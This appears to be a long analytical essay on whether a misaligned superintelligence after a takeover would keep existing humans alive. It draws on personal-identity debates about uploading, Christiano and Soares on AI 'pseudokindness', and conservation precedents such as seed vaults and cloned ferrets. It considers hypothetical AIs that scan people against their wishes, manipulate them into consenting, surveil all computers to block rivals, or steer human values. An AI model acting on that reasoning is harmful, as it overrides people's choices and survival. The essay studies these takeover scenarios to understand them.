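Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, imagines stepping into a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. The machine sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and somebody else now has his memories.

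This case shows that people can agree about everything the machines did and everything the man on Mars thinks and feels, and still disagree about whether Parfit survived. It doesn't show which of them is right.

In the next part of the story, a new scanner records Parfit without destroying him, but it damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks by video to the copy on Mars, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. They must be two people, since if you pinch one, the other feels nothing. So an exact copy with all of someone's memories isn't always that person. But this doesn't prove that the first copy was somebody else, because the original didn't survive that time.

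In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) adapts the story into an argument about emulation. Suppose a harmless scan of Dave's brain produces a digital Dave alongside the biological one. It seems natural to say that only the biological one is Dave. But then it is hard to see why destroying the biological brain would make the digital one Dave.

One reply is that Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely, so the digital copy is Dave only when the biological Dave is gone. Many psychological theorists similarly say that continuity preserves a person only if there is a single successor. Bernard Williams objected that whether you survive shouldn't depend on what happens to someone else. Parfit illustrates this with a traveller whose record goes to Mars and also to Io, a moon of Jupiter. Under the single-successor rule, the traveller wakes up on Mars as himself, then stops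 existing when scientists on Io build a second copy, even though nobody on Mars notices anything.

An AI that followed this rule would behave oddly. If it destroyed Maria's brain while scanning it, it would think she was alive in the computer. If it scanned her harmlessly, started the emulation and disposed of her body a week later, it would think it had killed her. It would therefore have a reason to choose the destructive scan. It could keep as many backups of her as it liked, but it would have to avoid running two at once.

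### Why Parfit thinks identity doesn't matter

Parfit's best-known argument relies on brain surgery rather than a copying machine. People have survived the loss of half their brain. Suppose each half of Parfit's brain could do everything the whole does, and surgeons transplant one half into the body of each of his two brothers, whose own brains are beyond repair. Both patients would wake up believing they are Parfit.

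Parfit imagines a man whose brain is divided, with each half transplanted into a different body. If only one transplant had worked, the man would have survived as that patient. When both work, he can't be both patients, because they are different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. The best description seems to be that he is neither. Yet his relation to each patient is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit concludes that nothing worth caring about is missing, even though the man no longer exists.

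According to Parfit, what matters is that at least one future person will be psychologically continuous with you. Whether we call that person "you" is only a question of words. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could have argued about whether either new party was the old one, but anyone who knew what all the members had done would have had nothing left to discover. Parfit infers that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival.

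People who tie identity to the brain therefore face the problem of two successors as much as people who accept copying. The argument is weaker against animalists, who deny that a person goes wherever their brain goes. David Lewis also defended the importance of identity by proposing that two people had shared the one body from the start and that the operation only separated them. On his view, oddly, the number of people in a room now can depend on whether an operation takes place next year.

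Parfit is more careful in a later work, *The Unimportance of Identity*, which describes what matters as psychological continuity "and/or" the survival of enough of the brain. An emulation has what matters if either is enough, but not if both are necessary. Parfit also admits that he wouldn't look forward to his copy's life as he looks forward to his own, though he suspects that this kind of anticipation has no real basis even in ordinary survival.

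An AI that accepted Parfit's earlier view would have no reason to avoid making several copies of a person. Parfit says that dividing could be better than ordinary survival, partly because it doubles the years lived. If an AI always valued more years of Maria's life, it might keep making copies of her. It could then spend everything it had set aside for humans on Maria and the few other people it cared about.

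### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Chalmers also gives an argument for uploading. Suppose technicians replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly the same way. After 100 months, none of his original brain is left. It is hard to believe that he died in, say, the 37th month. If 1 percent seems too large a step, the technicians could replace one neuron at a time, and hardly anyone thinks replacing a single neuron could kill a person.

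So Dave seems to survive. If he can survive the process over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes, or seconds. At the limit, the technicians replace the whole brain at once, which is the same as destroying it and starting an emulation.

Chalmers uses the same process to argue that emulations would be conscious. If only living tissue can support consciousness, as some philosophers think, an emulation wouldn't be conscious and so couldn't be Maria. Dave's consciousness would also have to vanish during the replacement, either suddenly, when technicians replaced one tiny part, or slowly, while he went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. His argument assumes that circuits can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain.

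The weak point in the argument about identity is that many harmless steps can add up to a large change. Dave might survive each month almost completely and still be mostly gone by the end. It may also matter that gradual replacement has intermediate stages and instant replacement has none. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a version of this idea, based on how a thing's earlier states directly produce its own later ones. This view may mean that someone can survive gradual replacement but not a scan that destroys the brain.

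Parfit imagines surgeons who have to replace every cell in a diseased brain with a healthy duplicate. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or in one, removing all the old cells before inserting the new ones. The patient ends up with the same new cells either way. If survival requires the brain to continue existing, the patient survives the hundred operations but dies in the single one. Parfit thinks the order in which surgeons remove and insert cells can't matter that much.

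Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards thinking they would also survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one.

### From gradual replacement to a new person

The AI's substitutes for Maria differ in how continuous they are with her. If the AI replaced her brain gradually, her mind could keep working throughout, whereas with a destructive scan, her brain is gone before the emulation starts. The AI could also store the scan and run it thousands of years later. The delay itself seems to make little difference, since a person who woke from a very long coma would still be the same person.

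Storage adds a practical risk, because the preserved material might not contain enough information. In a survey reported by Gizmodo, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of around 40 percent for the chance that somebody could emulate a whole brain from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely. Even if the low estimates are right for today's preservation methods, they might be too low for a superintelligence's.

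If the AI had no usable scan, it might rebuild Maria from records. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence could go a long way toward reconstructing someone from their genes, medical images, videos and writings, and from what other people remember about them. But it would have to guess whatever the records left out. It might correctly guess what happened at Maria's fifth birthday party, but the rebuilt person's belief about the party wouldn't be a memory, because it wouldn't come from Maria's experience. How much of her survived would depend on how much of her mind had left traces.

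Finally, the AI could make a new person of the same type, perhaps another funny, impatient nurse. This person's mind would not derive from Maria's, so there would be no psychological continuity even if the two happened to match perfectly. Chalmers similarly argues that if somebody killed him and spared a twin who was identical to him molecule for molecule, he would still be dead.

The table shows which of these successors would count as Maria, or would preserve what matters about her survival, assuming that emulations are conscious.

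| Successor | Animalism | Continuity through the same brain | Continuity through any reliable cause, with one successor | Parfit's earlier view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual replacement | No, once her living body is gone | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Destructive scan, run at once | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scan stored and run much later | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction from records | No | No | Only if the records preserve enough of her mind | Only if the records preserve enough of her mind |
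| New person of the same type | No | No | No | No |

A ship can stay the same ship even if its owners replace every plank, but a brain made entirely of silicon may no longer be a brain.

A new person of the same type doesn't count as the original on any of these accounts. De re care therefore rules out the simplest form of replacement, in which the AI lets everyone die and grows new humans from recorded genomes. But reconstructing people from records could save almost as much, because an AI that already had the necessary records wouldn't have to delay its expansion to reach everyone. Gradual replacement, which has the best claim to preserve Maria, saves the least, because the AI would have to keep her alive until the process was finished.

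### What philosophers and the public believe

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 931 professional philosophers answered questions about personal identity and about a teletransporter that uses new matter. Chalmers reports that among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 percent thought the traveller survived and 22 percent thought the traveller died. Among those who favoured a biological view, the figures were 12 percent and 70 percent.

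In a larger survey in 2020, about 1,000 philosophers answered a direct question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teletransporter with new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

These figures include philosophers who only leaned towards an answer. In the same survey, 43.7 percent favoured a psychological view of identity, and many of them must therefore doubt that an emulation would provide the right kind of continuity. Some may have doubted that it would be conscious at all. Only 39.2 percent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 26.8 percent rejected this. Some answers could have been different if the uploading question had distinguished gradual replacement from a sudden scan.

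Evidence about the wider public is thinner. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed clips about two fictional uploaded characters to 128 people recruited online. Of these, 38 percent said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in an earlier survey. Only 28 percent would accept existing as a copy, and most worried that the upload wouldn't truly be them. More people saw uploaded life as a new chapter than as a direct continuation of their old life.

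The sample was small and wasn't representative, and the clips may have influenced the answers. We also can't infer much about a takeover from the question about a dying body, because someone who would upload to avoid certain death might refuse if they could stay healthy in a shelter. Religious and personal beliefs seem to matter too. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to morally approve of uploading.

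### What an AI would have to decide

More than a quarter of the philosophers who answered thought a person could survive uploading, and some careful writers on the subject agree or lean that way. An AI could think it had saved Maria by destroying her brain and running an emulation, without being confused or indifferent to her. It could have the attachment that the second reply to the cheapest-satisfier argument relies on.

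Greater intelligence might not settle whether the emulation is Maria. If souls exist, a superintelligence might discover them. But if Parfit is right, it could know everything that would happen to Maria's brain and to the emulation, and there would be no further fact about whether she survived. It would still have to decide whether to treat the emulation as Maria, and its training might have pushed it either way. Human writing contains both views, and a system that developers routinely copy and restart might find it natural to think of people the same way.

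An AI that remained unsure whether people survive uploading would be much safer. Suppose a patient AI gives a weight of a billionth to the survival of the people now alive. Sheltering them would take 15 trillionths of its resources, and uploading them instead would save all of that. If the AI saw no other advantage in emulations, it would shelter people unless it was more than 98.5 percent sure that they would survive uploading. With a weight of a millionth, it would have to be more than 99.9985 percent sure. This uncertainty protects people well if the AI treats survival as an open question of fact, but not if it decides that it simply cares about psychological continuity, because it would then have nothing to be unsure of.

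One reply is that an AI that cared about Maria wouldn't impose its own theory on her. If she thinks uploading would kill her, it would leave her in her body, and if her neighbour thinks he would survive it, the AI could upload him. This would resolve the problem without anyone having to settle what personal identity is. But the AI would have to care about what people want as well as whether they survive, and it would have to ask them before uploading them. If it uploaded everyone first, nearly all the emulations would probably report that they had survived, because each would remember having been the original.

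## Care that asks people what they want

An AI that asked Maria before uploading her would want her to get what she wants. This kind of care may give real people their best chance of being kept, because most of them don't want to be replaced. Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, which fits what Thornton and colleagues found.

With this kind of care, premise 2 fails for nearly every substitute. If Maria wants to go on living in her own body, then replacing her with a copy or a happier stranger, or storing her brain, doesn't give her what she wants. The AI wouldn't need the right theory of personal identity to see this. It also wouldn't need to have grown attached to her, as long as its care covered everyone who already exists.

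### Actual cows

Christiano made the case for this kind of care in 2023, in the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. People have tastes about what cows should be like, he argued, and highly optimised cow-shaped objects might satisfy those tastes better than real cows do. But people also care a little about real cows getting what the cows want. They try to work out what that is, and to avoid doing anything the cows would find crazy or perverse if they understood it. People kill cows to achieve other goals, but not for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weaker creatures in general, though cows would get only a small part of that.

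Christiano called this attitude kindness. Soares thought the word had too many other associations and renamed it pseudokindness, which means wanting existing weak agents to have their preferences satisfied. Christiano measures it by the share of its resources an agent would give to helping others get what they want. A "micro-pseudokind" AI would give a millionth, and a "pico-pseudokind" one a trillionth.

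The word "existing" matters because without it, an AI could make trillions of new people who wanted only what was easy to provide. If the AI cares about what Maria wants now, changing her until she had nothing left to ask for wouldn't satisfy her, because she doesn't want it to change her.

Some readers doubted that people are as kind as Christiano believes. One loathed factory farming, would spend a large part of their own money to end it, and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Another pointed out that we spend much more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals. These are fair objections to calling humans kind, but they weaken Christiano's argument less, because it only requires people to be kind enough to spare a creature when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Someone can be happy for chickens to die out and still refuse to kill the ones now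 alive for no real benefit, and farmers kill animals for products that people want quite badly.

### How likely such care is

Christiano objected mainly to Soares and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. He took them to be about 90 percent sure that an AI would have less than a trillionth of this kindness. But humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, have more than a millionth, so he found it strange to be so confident that AIs would have a million times less.

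He also thinks that messy minds have more chances to end up kind. Suppose an AI has *n* separate preferences, and each has a probability *p* of being a kind one. The probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each preference has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, an AI with a million preferences has a 63 percent chance of some kindness, and an AI with ten million has a 99.995 percent chance. But this assumes that the preferences arise independently. If all ten million grew out of ten basic drives, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the probability of some kindness would be only one in 100,000. Christiano recognises that the argument depends on how correlated the preferences are, which nobody knows for an AI.

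A sceptic could reply that we single out kindness only because humans happen to be kind, and that expecting it from an AI is as silly as expecting aliens to like ice cream because we do. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, so our interest in the question doesn't come from our own kindness.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that could explain our kindness, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding other people by imagining ourselves in their place. He concludes that an AI, with a very different history, would almost certainly lack that kindness. Christiano concludes nearly the opposite, because if ten things each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some of them or similar ones. AI training could also produce kindness, since developers train models to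 imitate people, who are often kind, and to appear kind themselves.

Christiano found one argument for pessimism compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly stupid, and it might have removed our kindness if it had kept selecting as they became more intelligent. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind lowered the AI's scores, which seems right for very small amounts of kindness. Competition between AIs after a takeover is a separate danger. One reader expected it to wear away any tiny concern for humans. Another replied that an AI could compete just as hard now and act on its kindness later, though that wouldn't help people who die in the meantime.

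*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that kindness might build on the ability to predict what others want. Two people can carry a table across a room without discussing who takes which end, because each predicts what the other would want. On this hypothesis, caring about someone requires only that you also value their getting what you predict they want. The essay's narrator doesn't care for ball-jointed dolls, but is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one, and would want to know if the friend lost interest. An AI that follows instructions well already has to predict what people want, so it may have most of what it needs to be kind.

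This is a plausible account of why kindness might be simple, but it doesn't show that an AI that predicts what people want would also care about it, which is the point in dispute. A con artist can predict what people want without caring about them. Other problems acknowledged in the essay include the possibility that an AI would learn to care about one person or a small group and ignore everyone else. The cheapest-satisfier argument could also still apply, because if the AI values the satisfaction of its internal model of Maria, it could keep that model without keeping Maria herself.

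An AI that picked up a trace of kindness from human writing might pick up a trace of cruelty too. A commenter asked Christiano why such an AI couldn't also enjoy watching its enemies suffer or having power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He was arguing only against the idea that an AI would be completely indifferent to us.

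### Soares's answers

Soares began by conceding that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people now alive would have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that the AI would satisfy them in the right way.

He thought pseudokindness was underdefined, because a person's preferences might be what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after much more thought. An AI could satisfy any of these and believe it was being kind. A baby is a harder case because it has preferences but none about growing up, so an AI that cared only about the baby's present wishes might have no reason to let it age.

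People can also ruin themselves with wishes. If an AI granted whatever anyone asked for, perhaps only the most careful people would still be alive and well afterwards. Soares calls this giving people power before wisdom. He gives the example of teenagers, who often have foolish philosophies and might permanently commit themselves to one if they could.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work this out, but he doubts that it would care about this particular version of our preferences, since training could have given it many others instead.

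The question of what someone would want may not even have a right answer. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants by the ants' own standards. The humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides that ants would probably like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants want here, since an ant that understood the choice would be a very different creature.

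If a superintelligence were as far above us as we are above ants, it might face the same problem with much of our future. But people, unlike ants, can say that they don't want to be killed or copied, and an AI wouldn't need a council to understand that.

Soares also thinks that helpers tend to steer those they help. He guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. He therefore doubts that humans are even micro-pseudokind in Christiano's sense. If he is right, we lose the one known example of that kind of care. An AI would have its own equivalent of friendship to teach us, and we might not like what we became.

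His last objection is that a preference an AI could satisfy with only a trillionth of its resources can still go unsatisfied if the AI could use that trillionth for something it likes slightly better. He might pay $5 for every fish to have its preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could buy a future in which the fish were satisfied and also came to understand friendship.

This is the cheapest-satisfier argument again, and it is strong on the earlier figures. Suppose an AI gives its preference about humans a weight of a millionth and would find people 1 percent more satisfying if it steered them towards its own tastes. Steering them would be worth ten billionths of its resources, nearly 700 times what it would lose by delaying a month to shelter everyone. It would leave people unsteered only if it valued their freedom from interference more than that 1 percent improvement.

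### When the help is unwelcome

Christiano replied that Soares had described a strange way of helping. Ordinary people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. A few utilitarians might help a species in a way it considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask the creatures first, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

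Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that the humans care slightly and will let the species live on a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will have such strong opinions about how to transform the species' society that the result will be as bad as death. Christiano thinks the first is more likely to be right, since respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence.

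Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Being nicer than Clippy*. An agent that only wants to maximize happiness in the universe would, with enough power, replace human bodies with whatever produces happiness most efficiently. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, so if they don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them.

Soares clarified that he was worried less about creatures that hate the help than about creatures that welcome each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He expected this because their preferences weren't very consistent and nobody had checked where the steps led. Asking people what they want does little to prevent this, since they would keep saying yes. But it does protect them from the main outcomes in the cheapest-satisfier argument, where an AI builds substitutes without asking and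 people end up dead without having agreed to anything.

### Seven readings of one wish

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops Soares's complaint by listing ways to provide "free people getting what they want". The table shows each one and adds whether asking people first would prevent the harm.

| What the AI does | What goes wrong | Would asking first help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
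| Grants any wish, within a small budget | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Yes, if everyone affected has a say |
| Keeps people apart and gives each of them limited wishes | Most people ruin their minds or lives | It might prevent the separation, but not the bad wishes |
| Builds a small world that fulfils all apparent preferences | Spite and vengeance fill it with pain | Partly, since victims would object |
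| Governs people by the values of the 2020s | The values chafe as humanity grows wiser | Yes, if the AI keeps asking |
| Lets humanity develop, but steers it | People become something twisted to the AI's tastes | Not if the steering also changes their answers |
| Counts all life forms almost equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes | Probably not, since nematodes vastly outnumber people |
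| Digitises every brain to save matter, then leaves people alone | The first to master the simulation become permanent dictators | Yes, if it asks before scanning |

Digitising everyone is the clearest example on the list of an AI satisfying its care for people with the fewest resources. The AI believes it has kept people and left them free, and it has saved nearly all the matter their bodies and planet would have used. Its mistake is that it starts respecting their choices only after making the most important one for them, which is whether to be digitised.

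Soares and Yudkowsky expect reality to be stranger than any of these cases, if it ever goes this way. The list is good evidence that the phrase has many readings, but weaker evidence that an AI would choose a bad one, because it doesn't show how likely each reading is. An AI that learned the phrase from human writing would also have learned that people don't usually mean these things by it.

An AI could know what people mean without caring about it. The supplement discusses giving an AI the goal of doing what we mean, which refers to humans and whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Nobody would then have to list every human value. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity could in principle do this one day, but not with today's training methods. The AI would still need the right notion of who counts as "humanity" and of what those people are trying to do.

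### Kindness under pressure

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this exchange took place, gave a different reason for doubt. He could imagine an AI at about the human level caring about what existing people want. But he expected the concept to stop being coherent once the AI became far more powerful and thought much harder about it.

Habryka compared this with the value people place on a continuous life with a good past and a good future. That idea works well enough now, but it would become much less clear if people could copy themselves, edit their memories and run slightly different versions of their minds. He thinks the terms "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" have similar hidden problems. An AI that resolved them might be kind to every mind that could exist, giving no special weight to those already alive, or it might be kind to some ideal human instead. For a language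 model, he speculated, this ideal could be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

Habryka thought it more likely than not that he would stop giving special consideration to people alive in 2022. Christiano replied that this was a claim about what people would come to want, and that he didn't believe humanity would lose 99 percent of its kindness to existing creatures by thinking for longer. He thought complete impartiality between existing and possible creatures was typical of utilitarians but rare among everyone else. Habryka answered that the people he was describing would believe they had finally understood what kindness was, and would not be giving it up for some other goal.

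Another commenter thought a slightly kind AI would guard against this. If it could see that further reflection would lead to something horrifying, it would avoid that reflection and steer towards a result it still recognised as kind. Habryka replied that the process wouldn't seem horrifying to the AI. He said many people have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and endorse the result, although the same reasoning horrifies him.

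Habryka is persuasive about how far two thoughtful minds can diverge, but his objection is strongest against an AI that decides by itself what kindness requires. If its kindness includes letting people refuse its help, they could tell it when its new theory had gone wrong from their point of view. This works only if the AI keeps caring about their refusals as its other ideas change, and Habryka would say that it could revise that care too.

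Another commenter denied that kindness has to face such pressure, since nice people don't search for the action that would count as nicest. The experiments on learned concepts partly support this. Their strangest results came from searching very hard for the highest score, and an AI that used its idea of kindness only to rule out unkind plans would have less reason to search that way.

### A trillionth and a billionth

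The exchange changed some minds slightly. In Soares's summary, Christiano's argument starts from a chance of about 50 percent that an AI would care in some intuitively reasonable way, because humans, the one known case, do. Arguments about how unusual humans are might lower this to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent. Soares still thought ordinary wish-granting was a much more natural thing for an AI to care about than doing right by people.

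But he moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He accepted that preferences about existing agents might be common enough to give this at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, but he hadn't settled on a view. He also considered qualifying his predictions that everyone would die by adding that an AI might later run some people's stored brains, though he didn't find this very comforting.

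Christiano agreed that the difference between killing people and storing their brains mattered for an AI with a trillionth of kindness, but he didn't think anyone had to die if it had a billionth. This fits the delays estimated earlier, since a trillionth would cover the delay from scanning everyone but not from sheltering them, while a billionth would be enough to preserve the whole Earth. So an AI could sincerely want people to get what they want and still scan them against their wishes, because it wasn't willing to give up more than a trillionth.

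### Leaving people alone

One reader asked Soares why a helper who was unsure what the aliens wanted couldn't leave them alone. A helper who worries that power or wisdom would ruin someone can decide not to give them any. This rule has an advantage over the others because it requires no theory of what is good for anyone. An AI that followed it wouldn't have to interpret people's wishes or predict what they would want after a thousand years of thought.

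This kind of care needs a theory of what belongs to people. Carlsmith describes a society in which some law-abiding citizens spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but most would agree that it is none of their business. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs. He thinks that if you woke up among peaceful aliens who made only paperclips, you should mostly let them carry on, even if you could put their factories to better use.

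But Carlsmith admits it is hard to say what properly belongs to whom, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory. An AI that didn't think the sunlight was ours could kill everybody without touching anyone, by surrounding the Sun and blocking its light. For the rule to protect people, what belongs to them has to include the sunlight that reaches the Earth, breathable air and a tolerable temperature. An AI might agree that it does, but the rule "leave them alone" doesn't settle whether these things are ours.

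People might also use their freedom to build another superintelligence. One commenter, who considered strict non-intervention a rough first version of pseudokindness, noted that humanity could still destroy itself even if it were free of all outside influence. An AI would almost certainly stop people from building a rival, if only to protect itself. That could be the only exception to a policy of leaving them alone, but enforcing it might require watching every computer on Earth.

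Doing nothing else could mean letting people suffer. In one of Conitzer's stories, humans may give ants information but not act for them. They can report where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse. A superintelligence that left us alone might let millions die of diseases it could cure. Real people would still be far better off than if they were replaced, and they could ask for the cure if the AI was willing to listen.

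The rule also has two loopholes. First, it applies only "if unsure", and a superintelligence may rarely be unsure. If the AI is confident that it knows how to improve people, it needs another reason to hold back, such as valuing their independence for its own sake. Second, the AI could replace people and follow the rule afterwards. The commenter who favoured non-intervention described it as treating people and their surroundings as a closed computation and letting it run, which fits the supplement's digitised humans as well as it fits an untouched Earth. The rule therefore protects people's bodies only if it applies from the day of the takeover.

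The AI may not be able to leave people alone if it wants to expand quickly. If its industry is going to boil the oceans, the AI has to move people into shelters, scan them or slow down, and some people will refuse both the shelter and the scanner. Even if it stopped all other work for a day to ask people what they want, it would lose only half a trillionth of its resources. But a superintelligence could probably persuade most people to agree to almost anything, and it would have a reason to, because uploading people would be much easier if they all said yes. Their consent would protect them only if the AI also cared about how it obtained that consent.

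## Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding as precedents

Conservation is the nearest real case of a powerful species with a slight wish to keep weaker ones. It is a poor model for an AI that cares what we want, because nobody asks wild animals how they would like to be preserved. If the cheapest-satisfier argument is right about people's wish to keep other species, we would expect people to be moving wildlife into freezers and cages, where it takes up little room, and using the land for something else.

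Ex situ conservation means keeping a species outside its habitat, as seeds, frozen cells or captive animals. Institutions have built up large collections of all three.

### Seeds in a mountain

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, cut into a mountain on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, stores spare copies of seeds from genebanks, which keep seed collections for plant breeders and farmers. Genebanks dry some of their seeds, seal them in packets and send them to the vault. At −18°C, the longest-lived kinds can survive for centuries. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) reports that the vault held 1,401,285 samples in June, averaging about 500 seeds each. In October, 21 genebanks added over 16,000 more samples, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

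Storing seeds in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault is very cheap. NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, operates the vault. According to NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Norway spent about €8.3 million on building it and another €20 million on an upgrade after water leaked into the entrance tunnel. Running it costs about €1 million a year, or about 70 cents per sample.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is used as a backup for living crops, not a replacement. According to the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, every deposit comes from a collection that breeders and researchers can still use, and has another backup elsewhere. NordGen calls the vault an insurance policy, and ICARDA, an international centre for farming in dry regions, has used it as one. ICARDA kept its main collection near Aleppo until the Syrian civil war cut its staff off from it. According to NordGen's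 *Annual Progress Report 2025*, ICARDA withdrew about 116,000 samples from the vault in 2015, 2017 and 2019. It grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and sent fresh ones back. By the end of 2025 it had nearly 125,000 samples in the vault, more than it had taken out.

Seed storage also depends on somebody continuing to grow the plants. Seeds slowly die even in the cold, so genebanks eventually have to grow new seed to replace the oldest samples. Coffee, cocoa and mango seeds die if they are dried and frozen, and bananas rarely make seeds. A superintelligence that stored people's brain states as data would have neither problem.

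The seed vault is weak evidence about how an AI that cares slightly would act, because people preserve crops like wheat mostly for food rather than out of care for the plants.

### Cells in liquid nitrogen

The Frozen Zoo in San Diego is a better test, since people have no practical use for most of the animals in it. Staff take a small piece of an animal's skin, grow the cells in a dish and freeze them in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance has living cell lines from more than 11,500 animals of 1,337 species, almost twice the number of animals living in its two parks.

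A frozen cell keeps an animal's DNA usable, but it doesn't preserve anything the animal learned, or the herd or forest it lived in. To clone the animal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with the cell's nucleus, then implant the embryo in a surrogate mother. For most of the species in the collection, nobody has done this.

One exception is the black-footed ferret, a North American predator. Biologists caught the last known wild ferrets in the 1980s and bred them in captivity. The species' recovery began with the genes of seven animals, according to WyoFile. Another ferret, Willa, left no living descendants, but the Frozen Zoo had kept her cells since 1988. Scientists have made three clones from them, beginning with Elizabeth Ann in 2020. In 2024 a second clone, Antonia, had three kits with an ordinary male, and two survived. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the kits were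 the first offspring of a US clone of an endangered species.

Biologists cloned Willa, a black-footed ferret, for her genes, because a population descended from seven animals is badly inbred and prone to disease. None of them thinks that Willa has come back. According to My Modern Met, the federal coordinator for the species told a newspaper that the clones had in effect added an eighth founder. Replacing Willa with an animal like her therefore fully met the programme's standards. This is a very pure form of de dicto care, since any healthy black-footed ferrets will do.

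Conservationists still want ferrets living on the prairie. They would have had no reason to clone any if frozen cells had satisfied everyone. About 370 ferrets lived in the wild in 2024, according to Newser's *These Ferrets Are a Marvel in More Ways Than One* (2024).

### Condors that still need zoos

The California condor, a vulture, is the clearest example of what people do once they have a species safely in captivity. Only 22 were left in the 1980s, according to the Peregrine Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 1987 biologists caught the last wild one. The National Audubon Society had sued to stop the capture and lost. Some opponents feared that nobody would protect the birds' range once it was empty.

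The fear was reasonable, because from then on the cheap way to have condors was to keep them in zoos. But the programme began releasing them in 1992. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026) lists 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 wild and 215 captive. BenitoLink reported a slightly lower 2026 count of 381 wild and 215 captive. Many people evidently wanted condors to live in the wild, and the zoo population was only a means to that.

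Wild condors still can't maintain their numbers by themselves. In 2025, 16 wild chicks left the nest and 22 wild condors died, but keepers released another 46 that had hatched in captivity. Lead poisoning caused half of the 324 deaths since 1992 whose cause is known. Condors swallow fragments of hunters' bullets when they feed on dead animals. California has banned lead ammunition for hunting, while Arizona and Utah mostly rely on persuading hunters to give it up.

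Captive breeding makes up for wild condors lost to lead poisoning, a danger people could largely remove by changing their ammunition. With 54 breeding pairs in captivity, the programme can lose birds to lead every year and still grow. An AI that had people's brains in storage could likewise become less careful with living people, without ever deciding to replace them.

### Whether the freezer displaced the forest

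Governments have agreed in principle not to use storage as a substitute for protecting species in the wild. Article 9 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, asks countries to conserve species outside their natural habitats "predominantly for the purpose of complementing in-situ measures", meaning protection where the species live. It also asks them to reintroduce threatened species into their natural habitats. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

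Spending broadly fits the treaty. In 2020, researchers led by Anthony Waldron estimated that the world spends just over $24 billion a year on protected areas, which cover about a sixth of its land. That is about 20,000 times what Norway spends running the seed vault. The comparison is lopsided because it sets all the world's parks against one building and leaves out every zoo and national genebank. But people plainly still pay for protected areas even though a cheaper method exists.

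The next table compares this spending with the tiny shares discussed in earlier sections, taking humanity's total income as $100 trillion a year.

| Share of humanity's income | Dollars a year | What it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 millionths | $24 billion | The world's protected areas |
| A millionth | $100 million | Running the seed vault for most of a century |
| A billionth | $100,000 | Running the seed vault for about a month |
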